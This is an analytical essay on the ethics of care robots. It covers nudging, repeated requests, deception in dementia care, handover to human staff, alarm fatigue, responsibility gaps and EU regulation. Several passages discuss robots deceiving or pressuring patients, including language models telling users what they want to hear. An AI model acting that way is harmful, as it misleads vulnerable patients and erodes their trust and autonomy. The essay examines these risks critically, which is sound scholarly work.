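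A nudge, as popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, presents a choice in a way that makes one option more likely without removing the others or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose. A robot that sets a glass of water beside the woman's tablet is nudging her, and she can see the glass and ignore it. A nudge bypasses her judgement if it works only because she hasn't noticed it. A designer can check for this by asking whether the nudge would still work if the robot explained it. The glass would still work if the robot said, "I put the water there to remind you." But suppose the robot mentions how many of her neighbours have taken their tablets because she hates to be the odd one out. That remark probably wouldn't work if the robot admitted the reason for it.

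Framing is harder to classify. In Soares and colleagues' study, it affected people's trust. A robot can truthfully describe either the benefits of a medicine or the harm of going without it, but a designer who picks whichever description gets patients to take more tablets is no longer trying to inform them. The robot could mention both.

A robot's wording also affects what other people think of a patient. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes a vignette study in which a robot summarised a patient's progress for a health professional, emphasising either how far she had complied with the treatment plan or what choices and difficulties she had faced. Participants thought the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot emphasised her choices and difficulties. A robot that reports a refused tablet can likewise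 influence what a nurse thinks of the patient before reaching the bed, depending on whether it calls the patient non-compliant or passes on her explanation that the last tablet made her dizzy.

In another experiment that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz review, groups working on a shared task carried out over half of a robot's suggestions, yet their attitudes to robots were more negative afterwards on one measure. A robot can evidently influence people who are coming to like it less, so a patient's cooperation is not a sign that she is content with how the robot obtained it.

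Family members caring for people with dementia told researchers that they wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. Their own attachment to the person made it hard for them to insist. But their reluctance also protects the person, because a husband who hates nagging his wife will probably stop when she becomes upset, while a robot nagging her for him has no reluctance to make it stop. The robot would not be neutral either, since it would be carrying out his wishes.

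Persuasion may also serve the company that makes the robot. Berlinger (2026) notes public concern that vulnerable users may engage with AI companions too much. One of the paper's co-authors heads the company that makes ElliQ, a companion robot for older people living alone. An invitation to keep chatting can sound as friendly as a suggestion to drink some water, but the invitation may do more for the company than for the user.

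### A machine that never tires

Repeating a request adds no reason to it, but it can still change the answer. Suppose that each time a robot asks, there is a 10% chance that a woman gives in just to be left alone. The chance that she has given in by the tenth request is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real patients might grow more stubborn instead, so the figure is only an illustration. But it shows how a robot could turn a probable refusal into a probable yes without changing the patient's opinion of the tablet. A nurse could do this too, but she would have to stand at the bedside and neglect her other patients. Asking again takes the robot almost no effort. A patient who cannot leave her bed can end the requests only by agreeing, so repeating them becomes coercive even if each one is polite.

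A robot's controls can make it harder for someone to refuse. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that reminds a care-home resident to take her medicine and detects whether she does. She can acknowledge the reminder or snooze it, but she cannot tell the robot that she doesn't want the medicine. If she has decided against taking it, she can only postpone the reminder, or acknowledge it and let the robot detect that she hasn't taken the tablet. A care worker elsewhere reviews the record several times a week, so it might be days before anyone notices her decision. A third option, "I don't want it", would let the robot stop asking and report the refusal at once.

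One reasonable limit would be for the robot to ask again only when something has changed, such as when the doctor has supplied a new fact or the last safe time for a late dose is approaching. This rule is harder to apply to a woman with dementia who has forgotten the previous request. She may never complain about repeated requests because each one seems to her like the first, so the robot should keep count for her.

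### Stepping in between patient and carer

A robot might also notice that two people are treating each other badly. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, and a carer may take the resulting blank expression for coldness or lack of interest. Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed a robot mediator to protect the dignity of both people when this happens.

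The mediator has two levels of response. According to the project's description, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, an "ethical adaptor" looks for moments when the patient feels shame and the carer does not show enough empathy. It responds only with body movements. For more extreme situations, there is an "intervening ethical governor", which can make the robot speak. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the governor from software meant to stop an armed military robot from firing unlawfully. The military version could only grant or withhold permission for one action, whereas the mediator has to choose among several. Its six rules come from clinical manuals and research:

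| Rule for the session | What the robot detects | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| The patient should not yell | A voice well above the patient's own average for some time | Asks whether the patient is upset, or suggests calming down |
| The patient should not use foul language | More than a set number of offensive words | The same |
| The patient should not interrupt | Speech that overlaps the carer's, apart from sounds such as "uh-huh" | The same |
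| The patient should not withdraw | Too little sound from the patient for too long | Asks whether the patient feels bad, requests an answer, or tells a joke |
| The patient should stay until the end | An empty seat for longer than a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Both people should be safe | A match with risks listed from the patient's medical records | Warns that it is not safe and asks them to stop |

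The robot gestures as it speaks, for example by turning its head to the patient. If someone breaks several rules at once, it deals with safety first. It also records which interventions have failed and does not repeat them when the same problem recurs.

Five of the six rules concern only the patient's conduct. A carer who shouts at the patient breaks none of them unless someone is in danger, although the purpose was to protect patients from being misunderstood. The rule about withdrawal could even add to the misunderstanding. Parkinson's often makes the voice quieter, so the microphone may register silence while the patient is talking softly. The robot would then mistake a symptom for a mood, as the carer does with the blank face. The rule about staying is also doubtful, because a patient with decision-making capacity is free to end a therapy session. The robot could ask why she is leaving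 without treating her departure as a violation.

An occupational-therapy expert who reviewed Shim and Arkin's design told them that the robot's responses must not blame patients. They revised the responses, but apparently not enough. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report that nine older people later watched videos of a Nao robot intervening in acted scenes of anger, withdrawal, leaving early and unsafe behaviour. The viewers approved of the safety intervention, but in the other scenes they thought the robot sounded judgemental, commanding and critical of the patient, which they found unacceptable. They would have preferred it to alert the carer discreetly and let the carer put things right.

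Nine people's reactions to actors are weak evidence, but their complaint matches the expert's warning and the one-sidedness of the rules. Their suggestion is good unless the carer is causing the trouble, for example by rushing or belittling the patient, because the robot would then have to alert her to her own behaviour.

A gentler design might react to the conversation without singling anyone out. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe Kip1, a robot that made a fearful gesture when a conversation became aggressive and a curious one when it was calm. Couples who discussed a sore subject beside it were as comfortable as couples beside a robot that did not react, and some paused or changed direction after its gestures. The researchers gave no figures on how the conversations changed. In another study, a Nao robot told people directly when they were too loud or talked too much, and they liked the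 feedback. But they had been asked to misbehave for the experiment, which may have made the criticism easier to accept.

### Kinds of deception

A robot can correct, persuade or intervene without deceiving anyone. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) explains the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the world, for example by telling a patient that her vitamin is a painkiller. Danaher considers this ethically equivalent to a human lie. In superficial state deception, the robot appears to have an ability or feeling that it lacks, such as affection. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability that it has. For example, a robot might turn its painted eyes away from a woman who is undressing while a camera on the side of its head continues to film her. Danaher considers this kind the most serious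 because it betrays her reasonable expectations of the robot.

A robot can deceive someone without its designers intending it. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024) points to evidence that language models sometimes tell users what they want to hear, whether or not it is accurate. A care robot that speaks using such a model might therefore falsely reassure a patient.

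### Pill-sorting and a board game

Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked people about deception in two situations. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deceiving her might keep her from giving up in frustration. In the other, a child is playing Connect Four, and an adult or a robot could let the child win by playing badly or allowing the child to cheat. The researchers chose pill sorting as a high-risk task, because wrongly sorted pills can kill, and Connect Four as a low-risk one.

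The researchers surveyed 100 ordinary adults online and 22 ethics experts. The adults gave their own opinions. The experts had to say what each of five theories implied: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, which starts from people's needs and relationships. The experts answered "uncertain" to 22% of the pill-sorting questions and 38% of the game questions, and the researchers left these answers out.

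They then tested whether people judged deception differently when the older adult was sorting pills and when the child was playing a game. When each had made one mistake and was frustrated, the difference was statistically significant only under the ethics of care (p = 0.03125). In the exact test used for small samples, this corresponds to just six experts who answered differently about the two situations, all of them stricter about the pills. When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, judgments were significantly stricter about the pills among the ordinary adults and under every theory except social justice.

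This is sensible, since a woman who wrongly believes she is sorting her pills well may poison herself. But the published p-values show only that people judged the two cases differently, not how many would accept deception in either. The cases also differ in the danger and the person's age. A survey that included a child sorting pills and an older adult playing Connect Four could show how much each factor contributed to the difference in judgments.

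A robot can also help someone persist with a task without deceiving her. Scheutz describes an autonomous robot that helps older adults with Parkinson's sort their medicines and varies how much it assists, so that they keep as much control as possible. If a user became frustrated, such a robot could offer more help instead of false praise.

### The case for a comforting lie

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia asks a robot every evening when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home. If the robot tells her he is dead, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, forget it by the next day and ask again.

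Many human carers would lie to her. Cox and colleagues explain that carers are advised to keep a person in the early stages of dementia in touch with reality, by telling her the date or the names of her relatives. Later on, this can cause distress, and carers may turn to "therapeutic lying", which is meant to benefit the patient and not the carer. If she asks for a dead parent, they might answer that he will come tomorrow. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her that he was going shopping. She expected him back soon and was less anxious. The paper also cites Dresser's ranking, which runs from distraction and redirection, through going along with a false belief, to outright lies, which are justified only as a last resort to protect the person from harm.

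The public seems to accept such a lie from a robot. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports an experiment in which 498 people each read one of three stories. In the medical one, a robot tells a patient with Alzheimer's that her dead husband is coming home (George Mason University, *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions*, 2025). In the others, a robot housekeeper secretly records the guests in a rented home, and a robot in a shop pretends to feel pain while moving something heavy.

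| What the robot does | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about the dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| Pretends to feel pain | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secretly records guests | −74.6 | 78.3 |

Participants found the lie and the feigned pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. Most of those who justified it said that it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. However, opinions varied widely, and the stories differ in who benefits as well as in the kind of deception, since the lie comforts the patient and the recording serves the owner of the house. Participants might have approved much less of a robot that lied about the husband to save staff a conversation.

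### The case for honesty

The strongest reasons for a robot to be honest concern what it can judge. A carer who lies well has noticed that the truth would no longer help the woman, and she can change her answer on an evening when the woman is lucid. Cox and colleagues doubt that a robot could tell these situations apart. A robot that gets this wrong would tell the woman that her husband is on his way when she remembers his funeral.

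Carers also find that a therapeutic lie may work less well the more they use it, so they have to think of another. A robot would need the freedom to invent new lies, and Cox and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would accept that. They add that carers sometimes deceive people because the carers are short of time. If robots are meant to relieve that shortage, they should make such deception less necessary.

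Lying also puts the robot's other work at risk. In Wang and colleagues' study of medication times, most participants believed the robot over the user's memory. This trust makes a robot's lies effective, but it is worth preserving only if the robot is truthful. If a woman catches the robot lying about her husband, she has good reason to doubt what it tells her about her tablets.

The robot can often avoid both lying to her and telling her that her husband is dead. If she asks when he will be home, it could invite her to talk about him, which is at the mildest end of Dresser's ranking. Family carers have asked for robots that would answer repetitive questions and steer an agitated person towards happier subjects. But the robot is no longer being honest if she asks directly whether he is dead and it keeps changing the subject. A person who knows her should answer that question.

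### Robot pets

The most common deception in dementia care may be nonverbal. Wang, Perugia and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia using social robots, many of them robotic animals such as Paro, a seal. Many of these robots purr, blink or seem to breathe. Most of the studies reported that users became calmer, happier or more sociable, but only nine measured these changes, and few of the measured improvements were statistically significant.

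It is often unclear whether users are deceived. One person told Paro that she loved it, but remarked while scratching its tummy that its batteries were there. Another recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others. Staff sometimes encourage the mistake. In one study, a carer introduced Paro to a man as a robot with sensors in its whiskers, but someone also told him that Paro seemed to like him. Wang, Perugia and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to say which robot features mislead people.

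The evidence that the illusion can hurt people is better. Some users thought a meowing robot cat was asking for something and became distressed because they could not provide it. One resident screamed and searched for her robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change the battery. According to Cox and colleagues, most people involved with robot pets in nursing homes grew comfortable with them after seeing them in use. But judgements about deception in dementia care have come mainly from carers and researchers, who seldom ask the people with dementia. Designers need not wait for that debate to end before making a robot cat that purrs when stroked and never cries for food.

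## When should the robot hand the decision to a person, and who answers for the result?

A robot that should not tell a woman with dementia whether her husband is dead can fetch someone who knows her. Designers handle many other conflicts the same way. The Andersons' Nao emails a doctor, and Townsend and colleagues' dressing robot calls a support team. Handover covers both passing a decision to a person and what the robot does while it waits. An instruction to "call a human" does not specify what triggers the call, whom the robot calls, what it tells them, what it does in the meantime, or what happens if nobody comes.

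### Alone with a patient at two in the morning

Suppose an 83-year-old man with diabetes lives alone with a robot that reads his glucose sensor and can bring him things. At 2 a.m. his glucose has fallen to 3.2 millimoles per litre, below the usual 3.9 threshold for low blood sugar. The robot wakes him and offers orange juice. He pushes it away and says he wants to be left alone. He may just want to sleep, and a competent adult is entitled to refuse juice, as he is to refuse a drug. But low blood sugar can make people confused and irritable, so the refusal may be a symptom, and without sugar he could lose consciousness.

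The robot would do better to combine the reading and the refusal than to rely on either alone, calling a person when his glucose is below a limit set by his doctor and he has not drunk anything within ten minutes. People refuse juice every day without harm, and a drink usually corrects a low reading. The robot can apply this rule without judging his state of mind. It should also take a second reading, because a glucose sensor can read too low when someone is lying on it.

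Whom the robot should call depends on what help is needed. A nurse on call can judge whether the patient is confused, but she may be half an hour away. His daughter would know at once if he sounded unlike himself. A neighbour with a key may know nothing about diabetes but be the only person who can reach him in three minutes. The robot may have to call more than one person.

Hospital staff often hand over a patient by giving the situation, the background, their assessment and a recommendation. The robot can supply the situation and background: two low blood sugar readings, insulin at ten, no supper recorded, juice refused twice. The nurse should make the assessment, and the robot can help by connecting her to the patient so she can hear him speak. The neighbour needs to know only that he has low blood sugar and will not drink.

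While it waits, the robot can leave the juice within his reach, keep a light on and continue reading the sensor. It should not hold the cup to his lips, because he has refused and a drowsy man can choke.

If nobody answers, the robot is short of time as well as help. A plan for calling people is safe only if:

time to confirm the problem + time spent waiting for answers + travel time < time until serious harm

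Suppose his doctor thinks he could be unconscious 40 minutes after the first low reading. The robot takes ten minutes to confirm the problem, then calls the nurse, the daughter and the neighbour in turn, giving each ten minutes to respond, before it calls an ambulance, which takes 15 minutes. Help could then take 55 minutes to arrive. If the robot calls all three at once after confirming the problem, and the ambulance five minutes later, help arrives after 30 minutes. Calling people one at a time is considerate when a man has missed a vitamin tablet, but in this case the delay could kill him.

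Adding more names to the list helps less than it seems to, because a broken internet connection would cut off all three people at once. If each of them answers on four nights out of five, the chance that none of them does is 0.2³, or one night in 125, but only if their failures are unrelated. The robot needs a second way to call out, and the last number on its list should belong to a service with staff awake all night. Where no such service exists, nobody should leave the robot in charge of a task that may need one.

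### Halfway through a transfer

A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for a person. A robot that is moving a patient often cannot, as with the man left hanging in a sling. Suppose a robot is helping a woman with weak legs from her bed to a wheelchair, and she tells it to stop:

| Where she is | Effect of freezing on the spot | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting on the edge of the bed | None, if she can sit unaided | Stop and ask what is wrong |
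| Half standing, leaning on the robot | Her legs may give way | Lower her back onto the bed |
| Turning, close to the chair | She has to stand on tired legs | Seat her in the chair, then stop |
| In the chair, with the robot's arms around her | It holds her there against her will | Let go and move back |

In the two middle rows, the robot keeps moving her after she tells it to stop. This is defensible because sitting her down is the quickest safe way to do what she asked. But if she called out because the wheelchair was rolling away, seating her would be the worst response. The robot therefore has to check the brakes and ask whether she is ready before her weight leaves the bed. Any handover must also happen before then, because a nurse at the other end of the ward cannot help with a decision that must be made in four seconds.

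The same problem is more serious in surgery. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) lists injury and death among the risks if a surgical robot powers down during an operation. Such a robot has to stop in a planned sequence that leaves the patient in a state where a surgeon can take over.

### Deciding beforehand which tasks to give a robot

Hospitals can avoid some handovers by not giving the robot the task. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) propose choosing a robot's tasks according to the purpose of each activity. People do a goal-directed activity for a result outside it, such as driving to get to work. An activity is practice-oriented when people do it largely for its own sake, as when friends meet for a drink though they could have quenched their thirst at home. Most care is both, so they describe a task in fine detail,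 separate its parts where they can, and allow a robot to take over the goal-directed parts.

One task that passes is collecting urine from children who are having chemotherapy, so that a laboratory can test it for toxins. A nurse can use the visit to see how the child is, but fetching the sample from the bathroom doesn't help with that. Fetching it can embarrass the child, and it endangers nurses, who often lack time to put on protective clothing against toxins that pass through the skin. Van Wynsberghe's imagined "wee-bot" drives itself to the room and waits for a nurse to confirm that she is there. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin, never from the child's body, and returns to her. She decides whether the robot takes the sample to the laboratory or analyses it and sends the result to the cancer specialist. She remains responsible for making sure the specialist gets the result.

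Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe do not work through a task that clearly fails their test, but the test implies that finding out why a patient has refused her tablet, and responding to what she says, would fail. The external goal is for her to take the tablet or make a sound decision not to. A robot can carry the tablet and record her words, but the rest of the task is paying attention to her, because the nurse chooses each question based on the last answer and may change her own mind. Taking that part away from the nurse would leave none of the practice that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe want to protect.

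Lifting is harder to classify. Some patients see it as transport and may prefer a machine that lets them get up without asking anyone. Others see it as a moment of trust with a carer, who also uses it to check how they are. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate and would mostly let the patient choose, though less freely in a nursing home, where staff have to coordinate many people's care. They also warn that once an institution has bought lifting robots, economic pressure may leave patients without a human alternative.

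The approach works best for screening out tasks before a hospital buys a robot. Conflicts can still arise in the tasks that pass. For example, a child may scream at the sight of a robot in her bathroom. The wee-bot's design helps in that case because the nurse is standing outside and can take over in seconds. However, the nurse still has to walk to every room, so the robot protects her skin but saves her little time. A hospital that bought it to save on staff would be tempted to remove the confirmations.

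### What calls cost the people who answer

Each time a robot calls a person to make a decision, it interrupts them. In *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses giving out medicines at two Sydney hospitals. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, and 13% more clinical errors, such as giving a wrong dose. Interruptions may not have caused all of the increase, because busy moments may produce both interruptions and errors. Still, a robot that calls a nurse about one patient's refused tablet may well contribute to a mistake with another patient's medicine.

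People also respond less to calls when most of them are unnecessary. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated in *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical response. Staff grow used to the alarms, turn them down or switch them off. Over three and a half years, the Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, 80 of which ended in death.

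Even a fairly accurate robot would add to this. Suppose two refusals in every hundred are dangerous, and the robot flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. It makes 1.8 justified calls and 9.8 unjustified ones per hundred refusals, so only about one call in six is justified. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining dangerous refusals would reduce that share further. The better remedy is to grade the calls. The robot can put a refused vitamin on a list that the nurse reads at the end of her round and send a message about a refused blood-pressure tablet, but it should ring her only for a danger that cannot wait. The doctor's estimates of harm, which the Andersons' Nao already uses, would be enough to sort the calls.

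A nurse who answers the robot may approve whatever it proposes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A radiologist reading scans in an experiment has more time than a nurse with a robot waiting, so hospitals should expect at least some of this bias on a ward. A prompt such as "Patient seems confused. Ask again?" encourages the nurse to say yes. The robot should instead report what the patient said and ask what to do, although that question takes longer to answer.

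When an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame protects the system and its makers. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame because she had been watching her phone, but her job required her to watch the road for hours in case the system failed.

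A nurse who supervises five robots could end up in a similar position. If she taps "approve" on her phone while washing a patient, the log will record the decision as hers. It should also record what the robot showed her, how long she had to decide and how many other calls were waiting. Slavkovik and colleagues would require her to accept liability for an override, but accepting it would not give her any more control.

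### Maker, hospital, clinician and user

A fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the particular failure. Suppose a patient comes to harm after a robot has called for help and nobody has come in time:

| What went wrong | Who should normally answer for it |
|---|---|
| The robot recorded "I've had enough" as "I've had it" | The maker |
| One nurse received the calls from 40 beds | The hospital |
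| The doctor entered the wrong limit for a late dose | The doctor |
| A nurse read a clear, urgent message and ignored it | The nurse |
| At home, a daughter muted the calls so that she could sleep | The daughter, unless the robot had woken her every night for nothing |

Real accidents often combine several of these, which lets each party blame another. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper problem. Someone can justly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had some control over it. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Blaming either of them would be unjust and blaming the machine would be pointless, so nobody would be responsible for some of the harm it causes.

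Suppose a fleet of robots learns that patients who hesitate to take a tablet usually accept it when offered again. The robots begin to press everyone who hesitates, a rule that no engineer wrote and no nurse knew about. They press a woman whose speech is slow after a stroke, and she swallows a tablet that she had good reason to refuse.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design these machines and what to hold one another accountable for. Her reply is persuasive in the stroke patient's case. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible for the bite even if they didn't know who would be bitten. The maker and the hospital are likewise responsible, because the maker chose to let the robots change their behaviour towards patients without a check, and the hospital chose to rely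 on them. Under Hutler and colleagues' Partnership Principle, staff need reasonable grounds to believe that a robot will act in line with the staff's own duties, and nobody has such grounds when the robot's rule may change overnight.

Robots that follow fixed rules leave a smaller responsibility gap, because a person wrote or approved each rule and a log can show which one applied. Matthias's argument still partly applies, because a patient may be harmed even when everyone takes reasonable care. Nobody then deserves blame, but the patient still needs an explanation and compensation, and the law can provide compensation without finding anyone at fault.

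### European law in October 2026

European Union law regulates care robots mainly as products, and several of the rules do not apply yet:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Since May 2021 |
| New Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
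| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the last three dates by amending the AI Act of 2024. Without the amendment, the Act's main duties for high-risk systems would have begun in August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

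Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26 requires a hospital using the system to assign this work to people with the training and authority to do it. In a conflict, then, a nurse assigned to oversee the robot must be able to overrule it. The Act does not determine whether she would be right to do so, or define a safe state for a patient halfway through a move from bed to chair. It also lets the hospital choose who has the power to stop the robot, and that person need not be the patient.

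Some care robots will come under the earlier date. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include physiological characteristics. Emotion recognition is on the Annex III list, so a robot that infers a woman's distress from her heart rate before it opens the curtains would probably come under that date. Other software may fall outside the high-risk rules, because the European Union now explains that software intended solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency has no safety function. Makers determine the intended purpose, so the status of a medication reminder may depend largely on whether they describe it as a convenience or as protection against missed doses.

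A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline may also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A delivery or lifting robot that is not a medical device normally falls under the Machinery Regulation. The regulation requires makers, where relevant, to build autonomous machines that respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and communicate what they are going to do and why. A robot that ignored a patient's "stop" would hardly be responding adequately, but the regulation sets no limit on how often a robot may repeat a request.

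The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act no longer applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must write the Act's requirements for makers, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. Under the amended text, the maker of a high-risk delivery robot will therefore have to make oversight possible. But the list of articles the Commission must carry over leaves out Article 26, so the AI Act will not oblige the hospital to put a competent person in charge of that oversight, unless the robot is also high-risk for another reason, such as emotion recognition. Employment law and the hospital's duty of care to its patients may require the hospital to do so, but they differ between countries.

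Under medical-device law, a robot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating disease. The glucose robot would be one. A device that monitors a patient's condition must have a suitable alarm to alert the user to situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. But the user can be a layperson, and the regulation does not require anyone else to monitor the alarm, so an alarm that woke only the confused man might meet the rule's wording. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch warned that healthcare robots often fall between medical-device law and the standard for personal-care robots, and asked legislators to clarify which category each type belongs to.

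**Product liability.** Under the new directive, a maker must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was not careless. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. If a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove, a court may presume a defect that seems likely. The directive closes much of the remaining responsibility gap. It does not cover a patient whom a robot pressured into taking a harmless tablet, because she has suffered no injury that the directive recognises. It also does not cover a hospital's poor staffing, so she would have to sue over that under national law.

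ISO 13482, a voluntary safety standard for personal-care robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still current, and ISO listed its replacement, which covers service robots more widely, as a final draft awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the replacement may be out by now.

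An earlier draft of the new edition, ISO (2024), has separate headings for autonomous decisions, stopping, hazards from power failure or shutdown, and moving a robot in an emergency, so its drafters evidently did not assume that a stopped robot is safe. But the draft excludes medical devices, and its scope is "limited primarily to human safety". It can help an engineer keep a woman from falling when she tells the robot to stop, but it offers little guidance on a robot that reads out her diagnosis in a shared room.

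The man with low blood sugar has the least protection if his daughter bought the robot. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, the AI Act places no duties on people who use AI privately. The maker would have to give the robot an alarm and be liable for a defect, but these product rules don't oblige anyone to answer the alarm at two in the morning.

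## Would giving the robot moral reasoning solve the problem?

A robot that could judge for itself whether the man with low blood sugar was confused would depend less on who answers the phone at two in the morning. Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent, meaning that it makes its own moral judgements instead of only following rules that people have already judged sound. Philosophers have argued for years about whether anyone should build one. For a long time they could leave open whether anyone was able to, but language models now answer moral questions fluently, so it is worth checking whether robots still cannot reason morally.

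### The dog in the care home

Much of the debate about building such machines responds to a critique by van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They collected the reasons that supporters had given and answered each of them:

| Reason for building artificial moral agents | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's answer |
|---|---|
| Robots in places such as hospitals will inevitably need moral reasoning | Machines can work where lives are at stake while people keep making the decisions |
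| It would stop robots from hurting people | Engineers already use guards and sensors, and people limit where they use dangerous machines |
| Complex robots will do things nobody predicted | People can keep unpredictable machines out of places where surprises are dangerous |
| The public would trust robots more | It is inconsistent to expect a robot to be unpredictable and also ask people to trust it |
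| Robots could refuse to help with wrongdoing | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, as when an elderly person asks for a fourth glass of wine |
| Robots would reason better than people | There is no agreed standard of "better", and people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill |
| Building one would teach people about human morality | Emotion and circumstance shape real moral judgements, so a program based on ethical theory reveals little about them |

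Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer the first reason by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt the frail people around it. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, has no moral role either, because it passes its estimate to an operator who decides what to do. They conclude that the supporters have not made their case, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically.

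But a therapy dog usually comes with a handler, who leads it away if a resident says she doesn't want it near her. The robot with the blood-pressure tablet has no handler, so whatever it does after the woman refuses is a response to her refusal, even if nobody meant to give the robot a moral role. The dog example therefore shows that a helper needs no moral reasoning when a person is there to do it, which is also true of Corti.

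Another of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples seems to weaken their argument. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to know the right thing to do. But the breathalyser follows a fixed rule and does no moral reasoning, whereas a person controlling the ignition could have taken her danger into account.

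Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also want makers to describe their robots as safe instead of moral, because calling a robot "moral" encourages patients to believe it cares about them. This is good advice for advertising, but safety is only part of the design problem. For example, it is wrong for a robot to read a diagnosis aloud in a shared room, even if nobody is injured.

### Care fitted to the person

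*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. They agreed only that the research was worth doing.

Adam Poulsen replied that carers work out what a patient needs while they are with her, so a robot that treats everyone alike gives worse care than one that adapts to each patient's values. He would allow a care robot only "limited moral freedom", which lets it make moral decisions in situations its designers have chosen, and only when safety permits. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that stops when something is close. It lets an impatient user take the controls and go faster, because it gives weight to his independence, but it takes them back if he is about to hit someone. Poulsen would not give this freedom to a surgical robot, because a moral decision during an operation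 might disrupt it and injure the patient.

Poulsen describes the therapy dog as having a moral role, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins used it as an example of a helper without one. His main point holds despite this mistake. A dog that understood what each resident valued would be better company, and he thinks the same is true of a robot. However, the wheelchair does not need moral reasoning. A rule such as "give the user the controls when he asks, unless something is close" would produce the same behaviour, and Townsend and colleagues' procedure yields rules of this kind. Poulsen's argument is more convincing when a patient's values conflict with what she says today. Suppose a woman who has always hated missing church tells the robot on Sunday morning to let her sleep. The robot would need some judgement to decide whether her request or her values matter more.

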